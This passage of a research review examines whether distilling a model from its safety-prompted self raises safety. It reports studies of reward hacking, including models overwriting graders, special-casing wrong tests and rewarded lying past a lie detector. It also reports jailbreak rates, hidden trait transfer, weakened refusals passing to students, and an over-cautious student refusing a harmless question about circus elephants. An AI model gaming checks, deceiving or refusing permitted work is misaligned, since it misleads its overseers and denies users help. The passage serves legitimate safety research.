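| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| | Outputs | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
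| | Activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

The Gemma result is more encouraging. Training on outputs cut ClearHarm attack success by 65 points, left the XSTest score unchanged, and lowered the score on the look-alikes by about eight points. Gemini became even safer but refused about a quarter of the look-alikes. The team had included no harmless examples in the training data and expects that adding some would reduce over-refusal.

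These models didn't always need to learn from their own answers. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on refusals from an older model, attacks on ClearHarm succeeded 3.9% of the time, compared with 33.7% when they trained it on its own refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with its own refusals, with attacks succeeding 2.9% of the time rather than 11.2%. In the sycophancy experiments, training Gemini on answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.3% to 66.4%. Training a model on its own answers may therefore do more to protect its abilities than to make it safe.

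A model trained for consistency learns to repeat its answer to the clean prompt, whether or not that answer is safe. If it answers a plain request for help with a burglary, it would learn to answer the disguised version too, so the team filtered out such cases. The team also tested the model on fixed lists of jailbreaks, including some kinds it had trained on, and didn't try adaptive attacks.

### Carrying safety from English into other languages

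A request can also be difficult for a model because of its language. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, note that models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in Swahili or Javanese. Their student sees the request only in the target language. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, also sees it in English, with an instruction to reason in English and reply in the target language. The developer needs translated requests but no translated answers.

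The method gives more weight to some tokens than to others. Let $H_t$ be the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the teacher's $K$ most likely next tokens, and $y^*_t$ the likeliest of them. Before scaling, the weight is

$$w_t=\left(1-\frac{H_t}{\log K}\right)\big(1-p_{\text{student}}(y^*_t)\big),$$

which is large where the teacher is confident and the student is unlikely to agree. The weighting helped on every model, though for most of them it mattered less than the English context did.

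They trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested in those languages and six others. Unusually, they also report the teacher's own score. The table gives average failure rates over the ten languages on two sets of harmful requests. The students in the table were trained on-policy.

| Model | Test set | Before training | Teacher with English | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
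| Llama-2-7B | MultiJail | 22.0% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| | PKU-SafeRLHF | 21.9% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | MultiJail | 21.2% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| | PKU-SafeRLHF | 15.8% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MultiJail | 20.3% | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| | PKU-SafeRLHF | 19.7% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | 21.7% | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| | PKU-SafeRLHF | 22.1% | 5.1% | 7.6% |

On the same requests, every student failed much less often than the same model did before training. Compared to the teacher with its English context, the Llama-3 student was safer on both tests, the Llama-2 and Qwen3 students were less safe on both, and the Qwen2.5 student was about as safe.

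The failure rates count invalid (nonsensical) replies as well as harmful ones, which matters most for Qwen3 in Swahili. On MultiJail, 61.0% of the Qwen3 student's Swahili replies were invalid and 6.7% were unsafe. Because the overall rate is an average over ten languages, the invalid Swahili replies account for about 6.1 percentage points of the student's 10.0% failure rate. Without them, the student's rate would be about 3.9%, below its teacher's 5.7%, but the teacher's rate may also include invalid replies.

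The Llama-3 student was safer than its teacher, even though its output distribution did not closely match the teacher's. Training reduced the divergence between the two by about 34% on the training languages and 30% on the others.

The student's results also depend on what the teacher sees. When Qin and colleagues showed the Llama-3 teacher a correct refusal instead of the English request and the instruction, the student failed on 11.6% of MultiJail and its score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 48.2 to 18.6. When the teacher saw the English request and the instruction, the student failed on 2.0% and kept its knowledge score. The researchers suspect a teacher that sees the answer teaches a shortcut.

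Letting the teacher change with the student was also risky. When the Qwen3 teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at each update, the student failed on 35.5% of MultiJail, worse than before any training, probably because the teacher lost the English safeguards it was supposed to pass on. The main students' knowledge and maths scores held up well, but neither measures whether they refuse harmless requests more often in Swahili or Javanese.

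### Training on a more permissive prompt

In the methods so far, the student sees a request that is disguised or lacks a translation. A developer can also give the teacher and student the same request with different instructions. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues call this recontextualization in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. The model writes answers under a prompt that discourages some misbehavior, then trains on them as if they were replies to a prompt that permits the misbehavior.

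In Snell and colleagues' method for context distillation, the student template usually adds nothing to the request. Recontextualization adds a permissive instruction to the student's prompt. For the burglary request, the teacher's prompt might include "Never help with a crime" and the student's might include "Legality doesn't matter here", but the same refusal follows both. If the student learns to refuse despite the permissive instruction, it might refuse more reliably when the prompt includes neither instruction.

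Irpan and colleagues describe their output-based training as a kind of recontextualization, since the model answers a clean prompt and then trains on that answer paired with a worse prompt. Inoculation prompting also changes the training prompt, but it starts from an existing set of answers that contain the misbehavior. The developer adds an instruction requesting that misbehavior to each training prompt, so that the model doesn't learn to misbehave without being asked.

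| Method | Source of the answers | Prompt during training |
|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | The model, told to behave well | Neutral |
| Recontextualization | The model, usually told to behave well | Permits misbehavior |
| Inoculation prompting | A fixed dataset that includes misbehavior | Requests misbehavior |

Azarbal and colleagues designed recontextualization for training with a flawed reward, where a model can score well by misbehaving. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request, a judge picked the best by a crude measure such as the presence of certain keywords, and the team fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers. Ordinary training taught the model to game the measure, but with recontextualization it did so less than before training. A general instruction about overfitting to the measure worked better than one describing the exact trick, so a developer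 may not need to predict every loophole.

In a coding experiment, one of the three tests in the prompt was always wrong, so a program could pass all three only by cheating. Recontextualization made the models less likely to write code that special-cased the wrong test. In another setting, it stopped models from overwriting the function that graded their work. When training rewarded both quality and sycophancy, the recontextualized model's responses were as good as those of an ordinarily trained model, and less sycophantic.

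The main results come from testing every model with neutral instructions. They show that recontextualization works better than ordinary training on the same flawed reward, but they don't show that the student is safer than the starting model when that model still has the discouraging prompt. The relative improvement was largest when the test prompt encouraged misbehavior, although the models still misbehaved most often with that prompt.

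In an early experiment, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B and rewarded it for lies that a weak lie detector missed, and recontextualization reduced deception. But the team later traced this to the changed prompts interfering with the reinforcement learning algorithm, so that many answers contributed nothing to training. Random prompts that caused the same interference worked about as well. With a stronger detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training did better than recontextualization.

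Reversing the contrast, so that the teacher sees the worse prompt, is dangerous. In this form of context distillation, the model wrote its answers under a prompt that encouraged misbehavior, then trained on them without that prompt. It learned to exploit its reward even when every answer in the training set was labelled correctly.

### How inoculation compares

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested inoculation on four flawed datasets. In one, every coding solution passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. They added instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to the training prompts and removed them for testing. With two of the four instructions they tried, a small Qwen model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, even though it had trained only on hard-coded solutions.

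The wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. In a maths task that taught sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Instructions that brought out more of the misbehavior before training generally protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. This is a problem for safety-trained models, which may refuse to misbehave on request. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the harmful traits. Finding a stronger prompt required trying ten rewordings, and the one chosen told the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor."

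An inoculated model can also still be prompted to misbehave. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on insecure code while telling them in the system prompt that they were malicious. The models rarely behaved badly by default, but the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought the bad behavior back. Even "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. An attacker who can write to the prompt could undo much of the protection. Recontextualization, by contrast, aims to produce a model that behaves well even when prompted to misbehave.

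That difference could teach a recontextualized model that it needn't follow instructions, because it trains on answers that don't do what the prompt says. In the lie detector experiment, only about a quarter of the model's answers were deceptive at the start, yet in some runs every training prompt told it to lie. Azarbal and colleagues found somewhat weaker instruction-following in several settings, including a drop of about two points on one standard test after the sycophancy training. Inoculation had a similar effect in one of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, where they used it on Reddit data that didn't contain the misbehavior.

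## Which of the teacher's faults pass to the student, and which new ones appear?

A student learns its teacher's systematic errors, such as answering every question about burglary that is framed as part of a novel, because the teacher's replies contain them. It can also pick up teacher faults that don't appear in any of its training replies. Training can add faults that the teacher doesn't have, including weaker refusals and shorter, less helpful answers. A student can end up without abilities that its teacher only suppressed, but this requires starting from fresh weights, and a self-distilled student starts from its teacher's weights.

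### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues used a system prompt to tell a language model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that referred to owls and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the remaining numbers, without the prompt. The copy came to prefer owls too. They called this subliminal learning. It also occurs when the training data is code or written reasoning.

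The experiment is context distillation with unusual training data. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the preference inside the models by comparing the average change that the prompt made to the teacher's internal activations with the average change that training made to the student's. The two changes pointed in similar directions. When the team removed this direction from the teacher's activations but left the prompt in place, students trained on the teacher's numbers barely acquired the preference.

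A single direction captured some prompts better than others. For four of the 16 animals tested on one model, adding the direction to the untrained model never produced the preference, and students didn't learn it from the numbers either. This suggests that students learn a general tendency from unrelated data more easily than they learn a rule with conditions. A safety prompt that makes a model wary of everything might pass on that wariness through replies about cooking. An exception for novels is harder to express as one fixed change to the activations, so the student would more probably learn it from replies that show it.

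### The theorem behind it

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason why the starting model matters. A simplified version of the argument takes a few lines. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the outputs of a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$. The teacher starts at $\theta_0$ and takes a small step of size $\varepsilon$ that reduces some loss $L_T$, for example one that rewards it for naming owls:

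$$\theta_T=\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta,\qquad \Delta=-\nabla L_T(\theta_0).$$

The student also starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one gradient step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, on any input at all. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on $x$ with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$. With squared error and a learning rate of $\eta$, the student's weights therefore move by about $\eta\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta$. The resulting change in the teacher's loss, measured on the student, is about

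$$\nabla L_T(\theta_0)^\top\big(\eta\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta\big)=-\eta\varepsilon\,\|J\Delta\|^2\;\le\;0.$$

The square can't be negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher on the teacher's own loss. If the teacher's outputs on $x$ changed, the step moves the student closer. The same argument works for KL divergence.

The result depends on four conditions:

- The teacher and student start from the same weights.
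- The teacher has moved only a little from that start.
- The student takes one small gradient step from the same point.
- The student's loss pulls its outputs towards the teacher's.

There is no condition on the training text, so a judge that removes every bad reply doesn't affect the argument.

A context-distilled student starts with exactly its teacher's weights and is trained only to match the teacher. However, the teacher differs from it by a prompt rather than a training step. Blank and colleagues' finding partly resolves this mismatch, because a change of weights could have the same effect as adding a fixed vector to a layer. If a safety prompt acts roughly like such a vector, self-distillation comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions, at least early in training.

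The theorem doesn't cover the thousands of steps in real training. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a longer run with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that meant nothing. They trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the first network's spare outputs, on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

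Each training step pushed the student only slightly towards recognising digits. The direction that matched the spare outputs and the direction that improved digit recognition had an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers cancelled the shared part at each step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs just as well. This method needs examples that measure the fault, so a developer could use it as a defence only after identifying the fault. A general defence, which held the student near its starting outputs early in training, reduced accuracy only to 49%.

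The theorem also gives the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained image classifiers on digits and clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. Students started from the original weights and learned only from the teacher's outputs on digits. A narrow, fully connected network picked up about 41% of the confusion, while two convolutional networks picked up almost none. To pass to the student, a fault therefore needs to affect the outputs that the student matches, at least slightly.

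### Does the starting model have to be the same?

Blank and colleagues found that a preference's direction in one model did little to predict another model's numbers, which fits the theorem. Later work shows that starting from the same model helps traits pass but isn't necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the training requests cover a broad range of subjects.

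*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied the starting weights, training data and size of small Pythia models. Among students trained on number sequences from a copy of themselves, 97% ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the teacher and student differed in both starting weights and data order, only 19% of students did, and the median gain was 0.8 points.

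The advantage of shared starting weights was less clear in on-policy training, where the students wrote continuations of ordinary text. Preferences passed between models with different starting weights about as readily as between copies. Much of this transfer came from the teacher's probabilities for animal names, which the student could learn from even when no animal appeared in the text. After the researchers removed those names from the loss, almost nothing passed from one Pythia model to a larger one, though a weaker effect remained between copies of the same model.

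A judge that reads only the student's text can miss faults passed on through the probabilities the student learns from. Rewriting the text may not help either. Tang and colleagues drew random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each one, and these still carried 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo, another model family. However, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the replies destroys the hidden signal.

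### How much weakened refusal gets through

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested whether a teacher's reduced tendency to refuse can spread to a student in the same way as a harmless trait like a love of owls. They took two chat models and subtracted some of the direction in their activations that produces refusals. They then trained a fresh copy of each original model on the weakened version's answers to up to 1,000 harmless requests, and a control student on the original model's answers to the same requests.

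The share of the damage that passed to the student is

$$\tau=\frac{\text{student}-\text{control student}}{\text{weakened teacher}-\text{original teacher}},$$

where each term is an attack success rate on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench.

| Strength of weakening | None | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, teacher | 1% | 14% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama-2-7B, student | 2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
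| Llama-2-7B, $\tau$ | – | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, teacher | 4% | 23% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, student | 6% | 12% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, $\tau$ | – | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The Llama students stayed safe until their teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, while the Qwen students became less safe at every strength shown. At the highest strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were broken text, so the result at strength 0.20 is more reliable. The team didn't repeat the experiment with a random direction in place of the refusal direction, so some of the loss of safety may come from training on a damaged model's output.

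Every student of a weakened teacher in the table was safer than that teacher, but only because it started out safe and learned just part of the fault. In context distillation the teacher is the safer model, so partial transfer would leave the student less safe than its teacher. Harmless replies written under a safety prompt might pass on some of the prompt's caution in the same way, but Konig and colleagues didn't test this.

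### Correct answers from a bad prompt

Faults can also pass through relevant, entirely correct training data. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong by Azarbal and two co-authors, studies reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A model was prompted to exploit such flaws and wrote code for tasks that each included an incorrect test. The team kept only the solutions that did not exploit the test and trained the model on them without the prompt. Afterwards the model hacked more than before training, even on tasks from the same source as the training tasks.

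A few hacks left in the data could have caused this, so the team read many of the dataset's 146 examples and searched for telltale words. They found and removed two or three hacks that their automatic judge had missed.

A likelier explanation is the reasoning that came before the answers. Half of the reasoning samples mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. The model may have learned to pay attention to the tests, which sometimes led it to hack them at deployment. Hidden signals like those in the owl example may also have contributed, and we can't separate the two effects using these figures.

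For safety training, this means a judge should check the reasoning as well as the answer. Deliberative alignment and ThinkSafe both train students on the teacher's reasoning, and a teacher could treat the rules as an obstacle in its reasoning and still give a safe refusal. The effect can also be useful, as in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, where replies written under an instruction to act ethically improved the student far more than equally well-behaved replies written without it.

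### Safety lost on harmless data

Distillation can weaken refusals even when the teacher is safe and the data is harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small chat models on about 15,000 ordinary instructions. Half of the loss came from the dataset's reference answers and half from the forward KL divergence to the teacher, a larger model of the same family.

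The team also varied the chat template, the markers that show a model where the user's turn ends and its own begins. One set of students trained with these markers and another on plain text. The table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, and every test used the template. The fine-tuned models trained only on the reference answers, with the template.

| Model | Test set | Before training | Fine-tuned | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, template |
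|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

Distillation with the template always did more damage than distillation on plain text. For Qwen, and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, fine-tuning on the reference answers without a teacher did just as much damage, so imitation wasn't always the cause. Context distillation uses no reference answers, so it avoids the damage that comes from training on them.

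Most of the damage disappeared when only one of the two models used the template. HarmBench attacks on Llama succeeded 13.4% of the time when only the student used it and 11.4% when only the teacher did, close to the 12.2% before training. These results suggest that the damage is greatest when the two formats match, since Llama also lost a good deal of safety when both models used plain text. That explanation fits the numbers better than Budathoki and colleagues' conclusion that the student's template is the main cause. A student may learn less from its teacher, good or bad, when their formats differ.

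In context distillation, teacher and student normally share a template, and sharing a template was the worst condition here. However, these teachers were different, larger models with no safety prompt. A self-distilled student starts in full agreement with its unprompted teacher on harmless requests, so there is little pressure on it to change its behavior.

Training on plain text also protected the models less than the table suggests. In the main test, which used the template, the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench for the Gemma student trained on plain text rose only from 16.0% before training to 19.2% after. When the team tested without the template, it rose from 19.9% to 41.0%.

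Subliminal learning also depends on format. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) trained Qwen students with the model's default system prompt and found that the hidden preference weakened or vanished under a different one. A developer who tests a student in only one format could therefore miss either kind of fault.

### Refusals borrowed from another model

Training on refusals can also make a model easier to jailbreak. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They tested the models on MultiJail, which also covers ten languages, some of them new to the students. The teacher, o1-mini, gave harmful answers to 3.1% of the test requests.

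| Model | Before training | All of the teacher's replies | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Gemma's jailbreak rate rose by 16.6 percentage points. Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, while Llama's could be chance.

A judge model classed a third of the teacher's replies as boundary cases rather than simple refusals. These replies discuss a sensitive subject, such as a controversial historical event, carefully and without giving harmful help. A strong model can do the same, but a small one may learn only that it should discuss the subject. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been before training, and Gemma lost less safety.

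The smaller dataset could explain part of this improvement, because less training disrupts the model less. Simple refusals may also have a drawback that MultiJail can't measure, since it contains only harmful requests. All three students got worse at school maths whichever replies they trained on.

The problem seems to have been the teacher's skill at handling boundary cases. In self-distillation, only the prompt can make the teacher more skilled than the student. In Qin and colleagues' multilingual experiments, Llama-3-8B became much safer on the same benchmark by imitating a copy of itself that saw the request in English. That student also trained on-policy, so the source of the replies may not be the only reason for the difference.

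### A constitution that shortens every answer

Even when the teacher and student are the same model, a safety prompt can itself make the student less useful. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a constitution and trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that reads images and text, on-policy with reverse KL. The student became safer but much less useful. On one set of requests, a judge preferred its answers to the starting model's 65% of the time for safety but only 25% for helpfulness.

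In one example, a user asks how circuses train elephants. The starting model describes the methods and explains why animal welfare groups condemn them. The trained student refuses to help, calls circus training cruel, and offers to recommend a sanctuary.

The student's replies had few words in common with the constitution, so it wasn't copying the wording. The teacher itself wrote shorter, less varied replies and refused more often when the constitution was in its context, and reverse KL then exaggerated this change in the student. Suppose the teacher refuses the elephant question 80% of the time and explains the subject carefully the other 20%. A student that always refuses has a reverse KL of only $-\ln 0.8$, or about 0.22. The student can therefore drop the teacher's occasional good explanations for as small a penalty as it can drop the teacher's occasional failures.

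Wen and colleagues describe the loss of detail with a simple geometric model. Each reply has a position $s$ on a safety axis, which becomes unsafe above some limit, and a position on an axis for expressiveness. The constitution pushes replies back below the limit but doesn't say what a good reply looks like. If the two axes aren't at right angles, part of the push changes expressiveness, at a rate of about

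$$\frac{\rho\,\beta\eta}{1-\rho^2}\,\max(0,\;s-s_{\text{limit}}).$$

Here $\beta\eta$ is the strength of the push and $\rho$ measures how the axes are related. At $\rho=0$, the push does not change expressiveness. At $\rho=-0.5$, expressiveness falls at a rate of $\frac{2}{3}\beta\eta$. The negative $\rho$ is an assumption, so the model illustrates the problem but does not predict its size.

Adding some forward KL didn't solve the problem. The student kept most of its helpfulness, but its safety score fell to 51.5% on SIUO, below the starting model's 68.9%. SIUO tests whether a model recognizes when an image makes an innocent question unsafe.

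To fix this, the team fine-tunes the teacher before distillation, with the constitution in its context, on two kinds of data. For ordinary requests, they use the model's original answers, which teaches it to keep its normal style when it sees the constitution. For safety requests, they take answers that stronger models wrote under the constitution, filter them with a judge, have the starting model rewrite them, and select a set that matches the starting model's usual answer lengths. The student then trains on-policy from this teacher.

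The table compares the starting model with students of the plain and retrained teachers. The first two rows are win rates against the starting model, so 50% is a tie. The other rows are safety scores, where higher is better.

| Measure | Starting model | Plain teacher | Retrained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-V, safety | 50.0% | 64.5% | 77.8% |
| BeaverTails-V, helpfulness | 50.0% | 25.0% | 81.3% |
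| SIUO | 68.9% | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| MSS-Bench | 77.3% | 87.5% | 83.5% |
| VLGuard | 70.4% | 91.7% | 81.1% |
| VLSBench | 68.6% | 99.5% | 98.8% |

The repair restored helpfulness but reduced safety somewhat on three of the six measures. Leaving the model's own answers out of the mixture lowered the student's score on a visual maths test from 72.7% to 64.6%. Training the teacher for five rounds instead of two lowered the safety win rate from 77.8% to 55.7%.

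Wen and colleagues also report that the student outperformed its teacher when the teacher was tested without the constitution. This doesn't show that a student can outperform its prompted teacher. The retrained teacher had also learned from stronger models' answers, so the method isn't pure self-distillation.

Reverse KL may contribute less to the excess caution than the constitution does. In Fu and colleagues' comparison of losses, reverse KL led to slightly fewer refusals of harmless requests than forward KL. However, their prompts told the teacher not to refuse such requests, so there was less excess caution to amplify.

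### Abilities that a fresh student leaves behind

A model that refuses to explain how to force a window still has the ability to explain it. An attacker who can fine-tune the model may bring out that ability with a little training. Unlearning methods are meant to remove such abilities, but most only suppress them.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) shows that a student can imitate a teacher almost perfectly and still retain an ability the teacher lacks. The researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean, and an otherwise identical one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the divergence was close to zero. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which had started from random weights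 and also imitated the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

A model's outputs don't reveal everything in its weights. If a student already has an ability that its teacher lacks, training can make it match the teacher through small changes that block the ability, and further training can quickly undo those changes. Once the outputs match, the loss is at its minimum, so it doesn't push training to remove the ability itself. A student that starts with random weights has to build every ability it needs to match its teacher, and it doesn't need this one.

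The same approach worked when the teacher had the ability but suppressed it. Lee and colleagues applied three standard unlearning methods to models that knew Korean or could multiply and divide, then distilled each result into a fresh network. The students were much slower to relearn the ability than their teachers, so in this respect a student can be safer than the model it imitates.

A context-distilled student can't benefit in this way, because its training starts from the original model's weights. Self-distillation may train it to refuse every burglary request, but its weights probably still contain whatever information about windows they held before.

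Starting from scratch is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the weights only partly. They shrink the suppressed model's weights and add random noise $N$,

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

then repair the damaged copy by distilling the undamaged one into it. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, this is the same as starting from random weights. More damage made relearning slower but required more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing.

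On Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary pretrained model, the method made knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons harder to restore. It also lowered a general knowledge score by 4.9% on average, perhaps because the team could repair the model on only a tiny fraction of its original training data.

A safety prompt probably couldn't replace the unlearning step. A prompted teacher declines to help a burglar, but it still predicts the text of a locksmith's manual accurately. A fresh student would need to train on the teacher's predictions for such ordinary text to recover general abilities, and it would learn about locks in the process.

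## Does repeating the process raise safety round after round?

A developer can turn a trained student into the next teacher by giving it the safety prompt again, more time to reason, or copies of itself to consult. If this new teacher is safer than the old one, a second student can imitate it, and the process can repeat. In theory, repetition removes random errors quickly but hardly reduces systematic ones. The few tests on language models have had mixed results. In one, updating the teacher roughly halved the success rate of attacks but weakened the model's reasoning. In another, showing the teacher a harmless word such as "Excellent" in every round raised the share of harmful requests answered by two models from about 30% to over 90%.

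### Amplify, imitate, repeat

The idea of building safe systems this way comes from Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI. The method is called iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification. It begins with a model that imitates a trustworthy person. The person then works with many copies of the model as assistants. One copy might look for a meeting time while another checks the budget, and the person combines their answers. This team is slower and more expensive than a single copy, but it makes better decisions. A new model learns to imitate the team's decisions at the speed of a single model. The person then works with copies of the new model, which makes for a stronger team, and the cycle repeats:

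$$A_{n+1}=\text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}(A_n)\big).$$

Context distillation is one round of this cycle, with the safety prompt as the amplifier. Time to reason can also be the amplifier. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a language model that reasons at length and a successor that learns to give the same answers without the reasoning. The paper calls this a plausible way to quickly make models much more capable.

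The usual precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program's neural network started with no knowledge of the game and played against itself using a search algorithm that looks ahead. The network learned to predict the moves and the eventual winner, which made the next round of search stronger. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. fig points out in *fig's shortform* that the original AlphaGo used this search only when playing, whereas AlphaGo Zero also used it during training.

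In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) treats AlphaGo Zero's search as the amplifier and its network as the student. He suggests that letting a well-meaning model think for longer might make it smarter and more aligned, if the starting model is already close to aligned.

But every game of Go has a winner, even if both sides play badly, so the program's predictions can always be checked against the result. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out this difference, and a reply agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification. OpenAI also notes that AlphaGo Zero's method reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification has to build one. Safety has no equivalent of a game's result, so if several copies of a model discuss a burglary request set in a novel and wrongly label it harmless, nothing in the process reveals the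 mistake.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested on five toy problems whether the cycle can work without such a score. In one, the model had to find where a number ends up after up to 64 applications of a shuffling rule. One way to split this question is to ask where the number is after half the steps, and then where the remaining steps take it from there.

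A hand-written program took the person's place and split each question into easier ones. A second model learned to imitate this program, so the team rarely had to use the program itself. The main model answered the easier questions and trained on the combined answers. It answered at random at first, then learned to answer questions that needed no splitting, which made its answers useful for solving slightly harder ones.

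The model learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of demonstrations of how to split a question, while the directly trained model needed tens of millions of correct answers. So the cycle can be stable without an outside score. But the problems had exact answers and known ways to split them, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks like this. None of the problems involved harmful requests.

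### Voting against random errors

Amplification can make a model less reliable. If an answer depends on ten smaller answers and each has a 1% chance of being bad, the whole answer has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one bad part. Christiano therefore proposed two further steps. Reliability amplification reduces the chance that a model fails at random. Security amplification makes it harder to find inputs on which the model fails.

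The simplest form of reliability amplification is a vote. Suppose three copies of a model each decide independently whether to refuse a burglary request, and each wrongly complies with probability $p$. The majority complies with probability

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3p^2-2p^3.$$

If three copies each fail 10% of the time, their majority vote fails 2.8% of the time. A student that perfectly imitates that vote also fails 2.8% of the time, and a majority vote among three copies of the student fails 0.23% of the time.

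The table extends this calculation to less favourable cases. In the second row, each round of distillation adds one percentage point of new errors. In the third, every copy fails on the same 5% of requests, and the other failures are random. The last row covers a single request on which each copy fails 60% of the time.

| Case | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, perfect imitation | 10% | 2.8% | 0.23% | 0.002% |
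| Distillation adds 1 point per round | 10% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 5% of requests fool every copy | 10% | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Each copy usually fails on the request | 60% | 64.8% | 71.6% | 80.3% |

With imperfect distillation, the failure rate settles at about 1%, because voting can remove old errors but each round adds new ones. In the third case, voting removes nearly all the random failures but none of the systematic ones. In the last case, voting makes the model less safe because the majority is usually wrong.

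Voting resembles sampling at low temperature, except that copies can vote on whole replies instead of single tokens. The model in the earlier example refuses 60% of the time at temperature 1 but always complies at temperature 0. Three copies voting at temperature 1 would refuse 64.8% of the time, and after three rounds of voting and imitation the student would refuse 80.3% of the time.

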